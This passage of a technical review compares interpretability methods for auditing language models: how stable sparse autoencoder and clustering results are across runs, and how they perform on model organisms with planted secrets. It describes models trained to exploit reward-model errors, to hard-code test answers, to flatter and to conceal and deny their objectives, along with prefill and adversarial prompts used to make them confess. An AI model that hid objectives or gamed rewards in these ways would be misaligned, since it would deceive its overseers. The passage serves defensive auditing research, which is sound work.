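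Dai and colleagues used a somewhat generous matching criterion. They accepted any pair whose responses across posts were more similar than randomly shuffled responses would be, and with so many posts, even a modest similarity can pass. The dictionaries were also tiny, and an SAE that uses four of 128 latents is fairly close to clustering. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons that directly examines what each method discovers from the same data, and it gives no sign of a large advantage for SAEs.

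All three studies used embeddings of texts or images rather than the internal activations of a model under audit. Peng and colleagues make a good case for judging SAEs by what they discover, but their evidence doesn't show that SAEs discover more than clustering does. Testing that would require running both methods on the same activations and giving someone equal time to search each method's results for an answer they don't know, such as the secret words that Rumbelow looked for in altered versions of Gemma.

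## Whether a second run finds the same thing

An SAE starts training from random weights, k-means starts from random centres, and Exemplar Partitioning processes its text in a random order. Changing the seed can therefore give an auditor a different list of concepts. If a latent for bribery appears in one run but not in another, the second run may have missed a real feature, or the latent may be an artifact of the first run's seed.

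### Matching one run to another

The latents of two SAEs come in no fixed order, so researchers have to pair them before comparing them. They usually measure the cosine similarity between dictionary vectors and count 0.7 or more, an angle of up to about 46 degrees, as a match. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given vector would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15, so a match is very unlikely to be luck. But matched latents can still differ, since two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be at right angles to each other.

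The simplest rule pairs each latent in run A with the closest latent in run B, even if several latents in A share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose A has two latents for legal language, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 to one latent in B, and 0.3 and 0.25 to B's only other latent. The closest-match rule counts both of A's latents as recurring. The best one-to-one pairing has a total of 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, so the second latent is paired at a cosine of 0.25 and counts as missing.

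In real SAEs, the choice of matching rule seems to matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a 97.8% overlap between the latents that matched under the two rules. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds, took one as the reference, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its latents. A latent found in 91 of the 95 reruns has a reappearance rate of 0.958, with a standard error of about 0.02. They call latents stable at 0.95 or above and unstable at 0.05 or below. With two reruns, the rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

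### How much of an SAE recurs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a stricter test. A latent counts as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both match those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE matched nothing in the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

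Gerasimov and colleagues' results look more consistent across runs. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, with 52% of latents stable and 10% unstable. But their SAEs had only 16,384 latents, and they compared only the decoder vectors. Both choices make matches easier to find. On dictionary size, Paulo and Belrose saw less overlap in larger dictionaries.

More latents per token also reduced agreement in both studies, while longer training increased it. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. In SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, far fewer than in TopK SAEs, but the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance at a similar L0 (0.833 against 0.892). JumpReLU SAEs were between the two in stability and explained nearly as much variance as TopK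 SAEs.

Unstable latents differ from stable ones in what they respond to. A typical unstable latent is labelled 'the substring "wr" at the start of words', and a typical stable one 'the phrase "so as to"'. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable latents' labels and 11% of the stable ones'. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

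Many unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same part of activation space. If several features lie in one plane, an SAE might cover it with three vectors 120 degrees apart. Another run could rotate all three by 60 degrees and cover the plane equally well, but the closest vectors from the two runs would have a cosine of only 0.5, so none would match. Different sets of vectors can also cover curved features, such as the days of the week, equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a shared plane. The other 80 features reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25, even though the SAEs kept finding roughly the same plane.

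In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well. These latents filled a smaller space than the stable ones, but its effective size was still about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so knowing that space would barely narrow an auditor's search. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

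A second run can help an auditor catch a kind of false lead that a good label would hide. Heap and colleagues found that latents from a randomly initialised model can get convincing labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and also got high label scores, but few of the latents were stable across runs.

### What instability means for rare concepts

These experiments tracked whole dictionaries rather than latents for known secrets, so we can only infer what they mean for a rare concept. A second run does seem more likely to miss one, since the latents active least often in Paulo and Belrose's runs tended to be the ones missing from every other SAE. A latent for a company name that appears once in 5,000 tokens would be active on 0.02% of tokens, a ninth of the average for unstable latents in GPT-2.

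Discarding every latent that fails to recur would remove many latents for word fragments, but also some good leads. One latent in Pythia-160M responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865), yet its partner in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. The weak effect of unstable latents isn't a good reason to ignore them either, because Gerasimov and colleagues averaged it over ordinary text. A rare trigger would barely change that average, however strongly it affected the model's behaviour when it appeared.

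A rare concept is more likely to be found with more runs. If a latent has a reappearance rate of p, the chance of finding it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.25, four runs give a 68% chance. At p = 0.05, an auditor would need 14 runs for an even chance and 45 for a 90% chance. This assumes that some runs learn the concept. If the training objective gives a concept too little weight, every run can miss it.

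Recurrence also doesn't show that a latent is correct. In hedging, squared error pulls a parent feature's vector towards a child feature, and would do so in every run. An auditor can treat a recurring latent as a stronger lead, but a latent that appears once is still worth testing directly if its label is worrying.

### Predicting recurrence from one run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to use measurements from a single run to predict which latents would recur (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After training on a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at an L0 of 64, but only 3% at an L0 of 256.

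Six measurements, including a latent's frequency and average strength, together predicted stability with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frequency alone was a fairly poor predictor, at 0.61. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's dictionary vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded latents were the most stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to be.

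A crowded latent may have more neighbours that it could match by mistake, so Lim and colleagues compared the tokens on which matched latents were active. The typical correlation was 0.90 for the best match and no more than 0.03 for the second best, so most matches were real.

The predictor also worked on other models. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.82 on Pythia-410M and, after Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements, 0.77 on GPT-2 small. Without rescaling, its GPT-2 score was 0.41, worse than chance. An auditor could therefore use the predictor on a new model without retraining it. It is least suited to very rare concepts, because Lim and colleagues left out latents that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. That would exclude a trigger that appears once in 20,000 tokens. A secret unlike anything else in the training text might also get an isolated vector, which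 the predictor would tend to rank as unstable.

### Pooling, solving for codes and shrinking the dictionary

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a more stable SAE from several unstable ones. They pooled the dictionary vectors from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its latents were slightly better at detecting concepts (0.673 against 0.656) and had better labels (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that involve switching latents off.

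Keeping only the latents that reappear most often across runs suits a general-purpose dictionary, but it removes those that only a few runs found. For an open-ended audit, it may be better to keep all the latents and record beside each label how often the latent reappeared. The auditor could read the stable latents first and then search the labels of the rest for worrying phrases.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the instability to errors in the codes that the encoder computes in one pass. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves for each code separately, as K-SVD does. It then recalculates the strengths to undo the shrinkage from the L1 penalty, and it discourages similar vectors from being active together. On artificial data with known features, it recovered nearly all of them. Across methods and settings, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds also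 tended to be closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90. This is the best evidence that agreement between seeds is a useful sign of accuracy, although real activations may not be sums of a few directions, as the artificial ones were.

On two vision models and two small language models, ConSDL's matched vectors from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. That was 17.6% above the average of six SAE types but only 1.9% above the best of them. ConSDL's lead over the best SAE type was larger for the codes, at 13.3%. ConSDL takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

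Duplicate vectors can make a dictionary look more consistent than it is. In one test on Pythia-160M, removing ConSDL's penalty on similar vectors raised agreement across seeds slightly, from 0.81 to 0.84. But 3,191 of the 12,288 vectors in the dictionary trained without the penalty were duplicates, which make it easier to match vectors between runs. Agreement scores should therefore be reported with the number of duplicates.

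A simpler remedy is to add a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried this in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, using TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. The share of latents surviving training that passed a strict test like Paulo and Belrose's increased from under 2% to about 35%.

However, about 90% of the penalised SAE's latents died, leaving 1,699 live out of 16,384 at an L0 of 40. About 35% of the live latents were shared, or roughly 600, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of repeatable latents perhaps doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that training a smaller SAE might work as well. The penalty probably removes weakly used latents first, which is a disadvantage for an auditor looking for something rare.

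### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used clustering to stabilise an SAE. They ran k-means on the activations of a vision model, which gave 32,000 centroids, and required every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of centroids plus a small correction:

D = WC + Λ

Each dictionary vector (a row of D) is a weighted average of the centroids (the rows of C) plus a correction of limited size from Λ. The weights in each row of W are nonnegative and sum to 1. This keeps the dictionary close to real data, which should make different runs produce more similar dictionaries. On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched vectors from different runs rose from 0.54 with a TopK SAE to 0.93 with this method, with almost no loss of explained variance.

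Brzozowski and Chung argue that the experiment couldn't have shown that training leads different runs to the same dictionary. Every run started its dictionary vectors at the same centroids, so the dictionaries were identical before training. The agreement of 0.93 at the end may mean only that they didn't move far. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end, from stabilization, in which runs that start apart come together. Only stabilization suggests that the data lead different runs to the same answer.

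One test for stabilization started archetypal SAEs from random dictionaries on Pythia-160M and tracked the average cosine distance between runs, which fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seemed to slow the runs' convergence. Another test removed the constraint but kept the shared starting centroids. The table gives the distance between two runs' dictionaries after one-to-one matching, where lower means closer agreement.

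| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one, so the constraint was not responsible for the agreement.

The second objection is that, without centring, the offset shared by all activations gives even unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity. Fel and colleagues describe standardising the activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

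The criticism of the stability claim is convincing, although it rests on one class of images, one layer of a small language model, and one group of settings. It doesn't affect the archetypal SAE's other results. When Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and looked for one unit per object, archetypal SAEs detected the objects with 95 to 96% accuracy, compared with 81 to 83% for TopK SAEs and 76 to 77% for k-means.

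### More training data

Reconstruction error is a poor indicator of whether a dictionary will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the smaller runs preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the large one. But for BatchTopK SAEs, the share of latents that strictly matched the large run was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

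Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder vector and matching by decoder vector gave the same partner for two-thirds of the BatchTopK latents, so the small dictionary had some relation to the large one. But partners can have quite different meanings. In one pair with medium similarity, a latent for medical topics in the small SAE was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code in the large SAE.

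Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not independent reruns. In two of their three example pairs, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less. An auditor who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may therefore be stopping too early to trust individual latents.

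### Reruns of k-means and maps

Starting in 2006, Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and others developed a theory of k-means stability. They assumed that the algorithm always finds the lowest-error grouping of its sample. Under that assumption, as the samples grow, runs on different samples agree if one grouping is best for the whole population and disagree if several are equally good.

Suppose k-means is run with k = 2 on three equal groups that lie on a line at 0, 10 and 20. Merging the middle group with the left one gives the same squared error as merging it with the right one, so chance differences between samples decide the result. If the groups are at 0, 10 and 14, merging the last two gives a clearly lower error, and every large sample leads to that answer. This result is stable even though k-means has returned two clusters for three groups, so an auditor can't use agreement between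 runs to show that k is right. In practice, poor starting centres can also make runs disagree.

Fel and colleagues (2023) compared methods for extracting concepts from image classifiers and measured how much the concepts changed when they came from different sets of 1,000 images. Lower scores mean more stable concepts. Across the three classifiers, K-means scored 0.04 to 0.08, NMF 0.14 to 0.17, and PCA 0.38 to 0.43. PCA's poor score makes sense if several directions have nearly the same variance, because a small change in the sample can then rotate them.

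Two runs of a map are better compared by checking whether the same activations remain neighbours than by comparing positions on the page. A self-organizing map can come out mirrored with exactly the same quantization and topographic errors. The t-SNE loss depends only on the distances between dots, so rotating or mirroring the plot doesn't change it. Comparing positions would therefore make good reruns look bad.

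Reruns can also make a result look more stable than it is. Common software for t-SNE and UMAP starts from a layout computed from the data, so different seeds begin in nearly the same place. Agreement between the final layouts may partly reflect this shared start, as with archetypal SAEs. A stricter check would use random starting layouts and different samples of activations.

### Exemplar Partitioning with the text reshuffled

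Rumbelow measured how much the order of the text matters by building five dictionaries from Gemma-2-2B at each of three thresholds, reshuffling the text each time. The Hungarian algorithm paired regions across dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their means, which depend less on order than the exemplars do. A region's stability is its average cosine similarity with its partners in the other four dictionaries.

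Rumbelow also looked for a way to predict a region's stability from one dictionary. The score is

D = log₁₀(|C|c²)

where |C| is the number of activations in the region and c is its coherence. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 scores log₁₀(250), or 2.4. A tight region with five members and a coherence of 0.9 scores only 0.6. The reasoning is that a mean is more reliable when it averages many activations that point the same way.

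The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68 at all three thresholds. The top fifth of regions by D had an average matched cosine of about 0.81, and the bottom fifth had about 0.60. The number of members alone had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with stability, so most of D's predictive power comes from size.

Rumbelow suggests setting low-scoring regions aside before interpreting a dictionary. That would be risky in an open-ended audit, because a region for a rare concept has few members and so tends to score low. Rebuilding the dictionary and checking whether the region reappears would be safer. With about 5,000 regions, one build takes around 5 million tokens, so 20 builds would use 100 million, a tenth of what Gerasimov and colleagues used for a single SAE.

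Some of the agreement follows from the method itself, because two dictionaries with the same threshold cover the same activations. Most regions in one will therefore have a fairly close neighbour in the other, even if their boundaries differ. Lim and colleagues addressed a similar concern about SAEs by randomly rotating one of the two dictionaries, after which no vector had a match above 0.7. For Exemplar Partitioning, a useful control would compare regions against randomly drawn activations.

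### Why the numbers don't line up

It is tempting to set the 0.60 to 0.81 for Exemplar Partitioning beside the 30% for SAEs on Llama and conclude that clustering is more repeatable. But one is an average cosine and the other a share of latents above a threshold. If half the latents in a dictionary had a cosine of 1 with their partners and half had 0.4, the average would be 0.7 and the share 50%. If every latent had 0.69, the average would be almost the same and the share would be zero. The tests also varied different things:

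| Method and model | What changed between runs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, Llama 3 8B | starting weights | encoder and decoder cosines both at least 0.7 | 30% of latents |
| SAE, GPT-2 | starting weights | decoder cosine at least 0.7 | mean rate about 0.75 |
| TopK SAE, DINOv2 | random seed | average matched cosine | 0.54 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, Gemma-2-2B | order of the text | average matched cosine | 0.60 to 0.81 |
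| K-means, image classifiers | set of images | matching score, lower is better | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The SAE studies on Llama and GPT-2 used the same data in the same order for every run, which probably makes the latents easier to match. Results can differ widely even for the same kind of SAE on the same layer. For TopK SAEs at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents stable, while Jedryszek and Crook found under 2% shared without their penalty. Jedryszek and Crook used a stricter test and a dictionary twice as large. The stricter test can't explain the whole gap, because fewer than 10% of their latents passed even when judged only on their decoder vectors.

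Two of the studies on image models come close to comparing clustering and SAEs. In the 2023 study, k-means was more stable than NMF. In the archetypal study, two variants of NMF had average matched cosines of about 0.93, compared with 0.54 to 0.71 for standard SAEs. Together, these results suggest that k-means is more repeatable than an SAE, but the evidence is weak because the 2023 study extracted about 20 concepts per class of image, while the archetypal study used dictionaries of 2,000 vectors. The NMF vectors in the archetypal study also varied mostly along about six directions, so many must have been similar, which makes them easier to match.

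A direct comparison would run k-means and an SAE on the same centred activations, with the same number of vectors, and vary the starting point and the data separately. It should also report results for rare and common concepts separately, because a method could find nearly the same common concepts in every run but different rare ones.

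## Tests on models with planted secrets

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the method failed or the model had no secret. Researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour or fact into a test model, called a model organism, and ask auditors who don't know the secret to look for it. Because the researchers know the secret, they can count how often each method finds it. The best of these tests also require auditors to notice the right latent or region among thousands, a step that benchmarks with named concepts leave out.

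A planted secret is probably easier to find than one that arises by accident. Researchers usually add it late in training with a small set of texts on one subject, and this can bias the model's activations towards the secret even when the conversation is about something else. A trait that develops gradually from varied training data may leave a weaker signal in the activations.

### The 2025 auditing game

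Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe a game that they ran at Anthropic in 2025. The secret concerned reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings of a chatbot's replies. Developers use their scores to train chatbots, so a chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, in three steps:

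1. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then continued the model's training on machine-written news articles, abstracts and memos that reported these errors as fact.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first on example replies and then with reinforcement learning.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective, partly by attacking it with prompts designed to extract a confession.

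The finished model also exploited the other five errors, which it had encountered only in the documents, and new ones from news articles in its prompt. It had therefore learned something more general than 47 separate behaviors.

Four teams who knew none of this then audited the model. They had to explain one odd habit, ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and list related behaviours. A report passed if it traced the habit to reward-model errors and named over 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. In one sample, about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences (0.01%) came from the invented documents. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about these errors.

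| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, data, SAEs | an SAE latent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights, data, SAEs | SAE latents and prefilled replies | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | weights, data, no SAEs | prefilled replies and searches of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | conversation only | no discovery | over 14 | over 70 |

One researcher on Team 1 entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read through the latents that were most active on the final full stop. After almost 200 latents, the researcher found one whose top training examples discussed reward-model errors. Team 2 first catalogued odd replies, then wrote a prompt listing them. The eighth most active latent on that prompt was for reward-model errors.

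Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. After openings such as "I should remember not to mention", some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search for those keywords when it found the machine-written documents by searching for a fictional name that happened to recur in them.

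Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. In practice, Team 3 didn't use the model's internals either, so access to the training data probably explains much of the difference between the two teams. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so their times can't be used to rank the methods.

### What the SAEs added

Marks and colleagues later found that semantic search, a much simpler tool, could have done the same job as Team 1's SAE, so the team's speed is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems. Semantic search converts a query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by their similarity to the query, without using the audited model. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. Since a latent's label comes from the training texts that activate it most strongly, Team 1's SAE may have worked mainly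 as an index to the training data.

SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour. In one reply about wedding rings, the model needlessly gave gold's atomic number, another habit that reward models supposedly score highly. A latent for reward-model errors ranked 18th out of a million on that text. Semantic search usually failed on such examples because the text doesn't mention AI and so doesn't resemble the documents. This result is better evidence that the SAE detected something in the model that the text alone didn't show.

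In another experiment, closer to an open-ended audit, Marks and colleagues ran 100 ordinary chat questions through the model and listed the latents that were active on over 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. They found 83, including two for reward-model errors. An auditor could read 83 labels in an hour or two and wouldn't need to suspect anything beforehand. However, they tried this only after noticing that one of the two latents was often active on the marker, so the method hasn't passed a blind test.

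Simple questioning also worked fairly well. One of Team 3's openings led the model to describe specific planted behaviours in 16% of replies, even though its training had included attacks of this kind. When the researchers gave the model plain text to complete, without the usual chat format, 11.4% of completions revealed crucial information. Even with an empty prompt, 2.4% did, which suggests that the documents had affected the model unusually strongly.

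The documents stated the secret explicitly, which may also have made it easier for an SAE to learn a latent for it and for a person to interpret that latent. Marks and colleagues point out that a real model's objective may not appear in any training text.

They also clustered the training documents, but that alone didn't reveal the invented ones. None of the eight auditing techniques they studied in detail clusters activations.

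### Models that avoid a word

Smaller secrets allow many more trials. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word without saying it. Unlike the secret in the auditing game, the word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints.

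To find the secret word with an SAE, Cywiński and colleagues recorded a model's layer-32 activations while it answered ten prompts. For each answer, they took the latents that had the highest average activation in a public SAE and matched them to words. With the logit lens, they took the words with the highest average probability at the same layer, excluding any the model had written. A method succeeded on a model if it produced the secret word from at least one of the ten answers.

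| Method | One guess per answer | Five guesses per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | not tested |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | not tested |
| Prefilling after three turns of the game | 70% | not tested |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | not tested |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| SAE | 35% | 55% |

Five guesses from each of ten answers can produce up to 50 different words, so an auditor would still have to choose among them. The SAE's most frequent guess was correct for only 10% of the models. The best method, guessing from the hints, needs no access to activations, but it works only because these models hint at their secrets.

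The follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), used three secret words and added two other kinds of secret. One model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and another gives advice that assumes the user's gender. All three kinds of model generate text denying that they have a secret. In an earlier draft, the training data for the word and gender models included no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, which made methods that read activations unrealistically effective on the word models. The training data in the final version had ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related text.

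For the follow-up, Cywiński and colleagues also improved the choice of latents by multiplying each latent's average activation by log(1/d), where d is the fraction of tokens in ordinary text on which the latent is active. This ranks rarely active latents higher. For example, a latent with an average activation of 1 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 6.9, while a latent with an average activation of 3 that is active on half of all tokens scores 2.1.

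When the models answered ordinary questions, information from SAEs and the logit lens helped a small auditor model guess the secrets in most settings. The same information from the original model generally didn't help, so the useful information came from the planted secret. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, every method largely failed if the secret was a word, probably because a model can refuse without using the word internally. On the other two kinds of secret, prefilling succeeded over 90% of the time, and the SAEs helped less.

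### Exemplar Partitioning on the hidden words

Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning, which groups activations around real examples, on 21 of these word-hiding versions of Gemma. Rumbelow ran 500 game transcripts through each model and recorded layer 32 activations only at the two formatting tokens that open each assistant turn, before the model writes its next hint. Clustering these activations gave 42 to 121 regions per model.

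Rumbelow then ran the same transcripts through the original Gemma and kept the regions that contained activations from the altered model but none from the original. To label a region, Rumbelow ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the region's mean. A token's embedding is the vector that represents it at the model's input.

In 17 of the 21 models, one of the remaining regions had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those the word came first. For "book" and "song", a region's top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians", bringing the number of models with a recognisable region to 19. Rumbelow found no such region for "rock" or "salt", even in six other layers.

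Rumbelow picked the best region for each model after looking for the known secret. Luck can't explain the matches, because even 121 regions with four tokens each cover less than 0.2% of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. But the result doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know the secret would have chosen the right region. A rule that searched only the two regions where the altered model's activations most outnumbered the original's found the word in 13 of the 21 models.

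The rule ranks regions by size, so it missed "cat", "chair", "cloud" and "blue", whose regions had only 5 to 75 activations. All but one of the 13 regions it found had at least 240.

Rumbelow also gave the top tokens from the highest-ranked region to a model that was trying to guess the secret word. This improved the guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made them worse for "chair" and "flag". For "chair", the region's top tokens were "Sure" and "OK", which reflect a change in how the audited model opens its replies. The choice of layer also matters. "Gold" ranked first or second at layers 28, 32 and 36, but below 20,000th at layers 20 and 40.

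Clustering's 17 successes out of 21 can't be compared directly with the SAE's 55%, because the tests differed. Rumbelow used 500 transcripts and the original model for comparison, and counted a success if any region matched the known word. The SAE test used ten answers and no comparison model, and an automatic rule chose the latents. Clustering's other result, 13 successes (62%), is a fairer figure because the rule behind it gives an auditor only eight words to consider. But that rule also relied on the original model, while the logit lens reached 75% without it, although with a longer list of guesses.

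The models' training may also have helped. Only three of Rumbelow's 21 words appear in the follow-up, so many of the models may date from before Cywiński and colleagues added unrelated chat. A direct comparison would require running an SAE on the same two tokens in both models, listing the latents active only in the altered one, and ranking latents and regions by the same rule.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with other tools on a much wider range of secrets. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The milder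 method used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. After its investigation, it made ten predictions, and a language model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

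| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Simulated user turns, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts for the tool, so the agent doesn't have to. SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. None of the 13 configurations used clustering.

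The SAE tool recorded activations on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active latents at each token. Because that list was long and noisy, another language model discarded tokens whose latents didn't share a theme. This makes the output readable, but it could also remove a single important latent that appears among unrelated ones.

SAEs did help the agent find the planted scepticism about AI regulation. In the version that was trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents about AI governance led it to ask about specific policies. But two of the tools with a helper succeeded in 15 runs, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, succeeded in 14.

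Another model writes code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't follow this good lead and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent, or a person, might have done better with the same latents, so the benchmark measures the agent as well as the tool.

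No method that reads or alters activations helped with a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, probably because general prompts don't mention Anthropic, so the activations never contained the trigger. Simulated user turns with a helper found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in the two versions with milder training, because the model itself produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. For secrets of this kind, generating text that contains the trigger matters more than whether the auditor then uses an SAE or clustering.

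### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

In AuditBench, the training method affected the results as much as the choice of tool. For models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

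These models may differ in how strongly they show the behaviour, which would also make some easier to audit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters. One quirk was mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. To control for differences in strength, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

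Quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in students, which learned the quirk from another model's replies. Quirks were also often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues mixed them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect, so the extra chat data in the hidden-word models may not have made that test realistic.

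Szablewski and colleagues didn't test clustering, and they left SAEs out of their main results because SAEs gave so little valid signal. Their findings still affect how much can be concluded from Rumbelow's result, because all 21 models contain the same kind of secret and probably had similar training. The 21 trials therefore provide little evidence about other kinds of secret.

Results can also depend on what the secret is. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three tools that use the model's internals helped it find biases about race, but one of them, steering, reduced its recovery of biases about age by 0.21.

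### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The comparison with the original Gemma was essential to Rumbelow's method, and SAE researchers make similar comparisons. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes crosscoders as an alternative to SAEs that can find features unique to one of two models. A crosscoder reads the activations x₁ and x₂ of both models on the same token and computes one shared code, from which it reconstructs each activation with a separate dictionary:

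z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + β)

x̂₁ = D₁z + b₁ and x̂₂ = D₂z + b₂

If a latent's vector is long in D₂ but almost zero in D₁, the second model has a feature that the first lacks. An auditor can then read these latents instead of the whole dictionary.

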